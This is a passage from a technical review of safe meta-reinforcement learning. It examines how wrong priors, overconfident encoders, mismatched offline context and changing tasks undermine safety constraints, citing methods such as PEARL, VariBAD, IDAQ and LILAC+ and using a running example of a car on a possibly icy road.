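The bound concerns reward, but the step about histories applies equally to cost. However, safe agents can fail the condition on $n$. An agent with a 90% check is allowed to drive fast when its belief in ice is 0.099 but not when it is 0.101, so a tiny change in belief can reverse its action and no finite $n$ is large enough. Simchowitz and colleagues give a similar counterexample, an algorithm that always picks a certain action if the prior gives that action any chance of being best. An agent that guards against every task with a nonzero probability is just as sensitive, although its errors usually make it too cautious. ISDAC's filter, which judges safety by a single draw from the belief, responds more smoothly to changes in belief.

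Simchowitz and colleagues tried to fix this by learning the prior from earlier tasks. They used a bandit problem with six levers and ten pulls per task, in which the levers formed two groups with closely related payouts. Compared with an agent that knew the true prior, an agent that learned only the average payouts did much worse, while one that also learned the correlations, from 5,000 exploratory tasks, did nearly as well.

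A wrong prior can also lead an agent to run the wrong test. In another problem, four levers reveal the task, and one of them is almost always enough because four of the sixteen tasks account for 90% of the prior. A planner that accounted for the value of information nearly always pulled that lever first when given the right prior, but spread its first pulls evenly over all four levers when given a uniform prior.

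These agents learned the prior by choosing actions at random, which a car can't do safely on roads that may be icy. Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues instead learn priors from existing data to tune robot controllers under safety constraints (*Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization*). Tests of SCARED by Moeini and colleagues on rare layouts, and of PEARL+ on shifted tasks, suggest that agents can tolerate a somewhat skewed prior.

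### When the encoder is too sure

An exact posterior is determined by the prior and the evidence, but a learned encoder's output depends on its training objective. *Task-Aware Virtual Training* (2025) gives PEARL's encoder objective as the critic's error plus a Kullback–Leibler penalty that pulls the latent distribution towards a standard Gaussian. Rakelly and colleagues weight this penalty by $\beta$.

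A simplified case shows why the resulting variance needn't match the agent's real uncertainty. Suppose the context already identifies the task, and the critic's error grows by $k\sigma^2$ when one latent dimension has variance $\sigma^2$. Up to a constant, the encoder then minimises

$$k\sigma^2 + \frac{\beta}{2}\big(\sigma^2 - \ln \sigma^2\big), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{\beta}{\beta + 2k}.$$

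With $k = 1$, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the variance from 0.048 to 0.091, although the evidence hasn't changed. A dimension that affects danger but not reward has $k = 0$ under a reward critic, so its variance stays at 1 however much the agent observes. If the objective used the probability of the observed data instead of the critic's error, with $\beta = 1$, the true posterior would be the best solution whenever the encoder could represent it. VariBAD's objective is closer to this.

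Engineers nevertheless treat the variance as a measure of uncertainty. *Context-Based Meta Reinforcement Learning for Robust and Adaptable Peg-in-Hole Assembly Tasks* (2024) uses PEARL for a robot that must insert a peg into a hole without knowing the hole's exact position. The peg collides if the robot gets the position wrong. The paper describes the standard deviation as the agent's uncertainty about the task.

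PEARL multiplies one Gaussian factor per transition, which *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (You and Kurniawati, 2025) identifies as another source of error. If each factor is the posterior from a single transition, the product counts the prior once for every transition. Suppose the prior has a precision (the inverse of the variance) of 1 and each transition adds 0.01. After 100 transitions, the correct precision is 2, but the product has a precision of 101, so its standard deviation is 0.1 instead of 0.7.

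To avoid this, each factor must contain only a share $1/N$ of the prior, where $N$ is the number of transitions, so the correct factor changes as the context grows. For example, suppose the prior has a precision of 1 and each transition adds 0.01. An encoder that is correct for 100 transitions then outputs factors with a precision of 0.02. After 1,000 transitions, the product of these factors has a precision of 20 when the correct value is 11, so the belief is overconfident. After one transition, the belief is about seven times as wide as the prior.

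Variational encoders such as VariBAD's have other weaknesses, according to You and Kurniawati. A single network may fit some contexts worse than others, and the encoder may give nearly the same output whatever the data, a failure called posterior collapse.

Researchers have rarely measured this directly. Zintgraf and colleagues plotted VariBAD's latent variance for a robot that has to find out which way to run, and it fell within a few steps, as it should. But variance can also fall faster than the evidence justifies. A calibration test would collect all the moments when the agent assigns a 10% probability to ice and check whether about a tenth of those roads are icy. Nobody seems to have published such a test for PEARL or VariBAD.

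The closest evidence concerns recurrent agents similar to RL². In *Bayesian Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Laplace Variational Recurrent Networks*, de Vries, He and colleagues (2025) fitted a Gaussian around the hidden state of trained agents and calculated its width from how the network's output changes with that state. The Gaussians were narrow but didn't converge to a stable distribution, so the agents had high confidence in estimates that kept changing. This result depends on how a distribution is assigned to a network that doesn't represent one, and de Vries and colleagues acknowledge that their model of it is partly wrong. But they found the same pattern under several assumptions.

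Overconfidence harms pessimistic agents most, because they rely on the tail of the belief. If the evidence supports a belief in ice of 0.1 but the encoder outputs 0.001, averaging over the worst 20% raises the weight of ice only to 0.005, and the car drives fast. CASRL, which draws its simulations from such an encoder, has the same weakness. A learned cost critic is less vulnerable because it is trained on the real costs that tend to follow each encoder output. It can correct for a variance that is consistently too small, but it can't recover information the encoder has discarded.

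GLiBRL, proposed by You and Kurniawati, restores exact updates. Neural networks turn each transition into features, and the model predicts the next state and reward as a linear function of those features with unknown coefficients. Bayes' rule has an exact solution for this model, even when the noise level is also unknown. GLiBRL had the highest overall return of nine methods on simulated locomotion and robot-arm problems. However, the experiments had no cost limit, and the update is exact only if the linear model is right. The policy also receives only the average coefficients, and a safe version would have to give it their uncertainty too.

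### When the context comes from another policy

An agent's own choice of actions provides no evidence about the task, but an encoder trained on recordings of experts who knew their task can learn to treat actions as evidence.

Suppose the recorded drivers drove fast on dry roads and slowly on icy ones, and never skidded. In the recordings, driving fast looks safe and driving slowly is associated with ice. If a car drives slowly out of caution, its context resembles those recorded on icy roads, so the encoder raises its belief in ice even if the road is dry. If the car drives fast and skids, its context resembles nothing in the recordings, and the encoder's output could be anything.

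*Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning with In-Distribution Online Adaptation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows how large the mismatch can be with an example of $v$ tasks and $v$ actions, where each action earns 1 in exactly one task. The experts always chose the right action, so every action in the recordings earned 1, and an agent trained on them expects to earn $v$ in $v$ attempts. In a new task, the best it can do is try the actions one by one until it finds the right one, then repeat it. This strategy earns $(v+1)/2$ on average. With 20 tasks, the agent expects to earn 20 but earns at most 10.5 on average.

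The IDAQ method gives the encoder only episodes that resemble the recordings. The agent first collects several episodes with task guesses drawn from the prior. It scores how unfamiliar each episode looks and uses these scores to set a threshold. It then repeatedly draws a guess from its belief, acts on it for an episode, and adds the episode to the context only if its score is below the threshold.

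Wang and colleagues compared three scores: the error of a learned model's predictions, the disagreement within an ensemble of models, and a low return. A low return worked best. Disagreement failed because models can agree on a wrong prediction. In the example with $v$ actions, every model in the ensemble learns that every action earns 1. This matters for safety because LAMBDA and CERL take the highest cost over several models, which wouldn't protect them if all the models had learned from recordings without accidents.

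On 50 sets of robot-arm tasks, IDAQ scored 0.73, where 1 is the expert's return. Without the filter, the same underlying method scored 0.53, or 0.67 when given an expert's recording from the new task. On one set, filtering by disagreement scored 0.49, compared with 0.62 without a filter.

Wang and colleagues tested their filter without safety costs, and it could be dangerous in tasks that have them. An accident is unlike anything in the recordings, so a filter that works as intended discards the episode that would have revealed the danger. If the car discards every drive with a skid, its belief in ice stays at 0.2 and it goes fast on four of its next five drives. The return-based score has the opposite problem when skids don't reduce the reward, because a fast drive on ice earns the full 20 and the filter accepts it as familiar.

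COSTA, the method in *Cost-aware Offline Safe Meta Reinforcement Learning with Robust In-Distribution Online Task Adaptation* (Guan, Xue and colleagues, 2024), collects its first trajectories with a safe policy, so the filter should have fewer accidents to discard. Two other remedies do not focus on safety constraints. *Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning with Weighted Policy Constraints and Proximal Context Collection* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) changes how the agent gathers context, and *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Flow-Based Task Inference and Adaptive Correction* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the distribution of learned features to detect unfamiliar samples.

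The same mismatch can arise without recordings if a designer adds a shield after training, because the shield changes the agent's actions and the encoder receives a more cautious context than it learned from. Run-time checking is therefore the approach most exposed to this failure. Running the shield during meta-training as well, as ISDAC does with its filter, should reduce the mismatch. Rakelly and colleagues found that PEARL worked as well with context from recently collected data as with context from the current policy alone, which suggests that the match needn't be exact.

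### When the task changes

A belief that assumes the task is fixed becomes harder to change as evidence accumulates. After 50 slow steps on a dry road, wheel slips have given the car about 5.8 nats of evidence against ice. If the road then freezes, it takes about 38 slow steps on ice to return to the initial belief. A fast step without a skid lowers the belief in ice to exactly zero, and later evidence cannot raise it again.

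The belief can allow for changes in the surface, for example by assuming a 1% chance at each step that the surface is redrawn from the prior. The belief in ice is then at least 0.002 before every step, so new evidence of ice can always raise it. But fast driving now uses up an averaged budget of 0.1 in about 50 steps, even if the road has been dry throughout.

Methods that increase their use of a policy gradually over many episodes do worst when the belief is wrong. If Ni and Kamgarpour's agent is choosing the fast policy half the time when the roads freeze, it skids five times per drive on average until its running averages have changed enough for it to return to the fallback. A conformal shield adapts sooner, but it too widens its margin only after its predictions have failed.

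*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) presents LILAC+, a method that is meant to act before conditions change. It estimates the current conditions and forecasts the next ones from how often each condition has followed another. In the experiments, a car merges onto a motorway while traffic density, other drivers' aggressiveness and sensor noise change.

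The forecasts affect three constraints, and an action must satisfy all of them. The first sets minimum gaps and times to collision for the current and expected traffic. The second compares the forecast speed of change with the fastest recent change from which the car recovered without its fallback, and tightens the limits if the forecast is faster. The third turns the remaining budget $B_t$ into a cost limit for the next step. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, this limit is

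$$\tau_t = \frac{B_t}{N_t}\cdot\frac{1}{1 + w_1 R_t + w_2\max(0,\rho_t - 1)},$$

where $N_t$ is the number of steps left, $R_t$ is the forecast risk, $\rho_t$ is the ratio of the required speed of adaptation to the achievable one, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are weights. With a budget of 5, 50 steps left and no forecast risk, each step may cost 0.1. If $w_1 R_t = 1$, it may cost only 0.05.

Dividing the budget evenly across steps discourages tests that have a high cost in a single step. If the car on the possibly icy road applied this rule to its expected cost, its budget of 0.1 would allow only 0.01 at the first of ten steps, which rules out the brake test with its expected cost of 0.05. The limit reaches 0.05 when two steps remain, but by then the test would lose more reward than it could gain.

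Tomashevskiy states five assumptions behind LILAC+'s safety properties: the estimates and forecasts are accurate enough, the constraints express the intended safety requirement, the budget is divided validly, some safe action or fallback exists, and conditions don't change too abruptly. The first is the most demanding, because LILAC+ evaluates an action's safety under a single estimate of the conditions. If it mistakes dense traffic for light traffic, it checks the action against the wrong limits. *All-time safety and sample-efficient meta update for online safe meta reinforcement learning* also handles changing tasks, and masks unsafe actions to make them very unlikely. This too requires knowing which actions are unsafe.

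The table gives averages over 30 runs with strong changes in conditions.

| Method | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 165.10 | 177.56 |
| Fixed constraints | 4.76 | 119.48 |
| LILAC+ | 1.55 | 109.70 |

Fixed constraints alone removed 97% of the violations. LILAC+ removed two-thirds of the rest but lost another 8% of the reward. It kept less clearance from other cars overall than the fixed constraints did, so extra distance doesn't explain why it was safer. Using all three constraints worked better than using only some of them.

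LILAC+ had to infer little about current conditions because its detector read the traffic density, aggressiveness and noise level directly from the simulator. Its only other input was recent safety events. The results support adjusting constraints when the agent knows that conditions have changed, but they don't show how LILAC+ would perform if it had to infer the change from its own driving.
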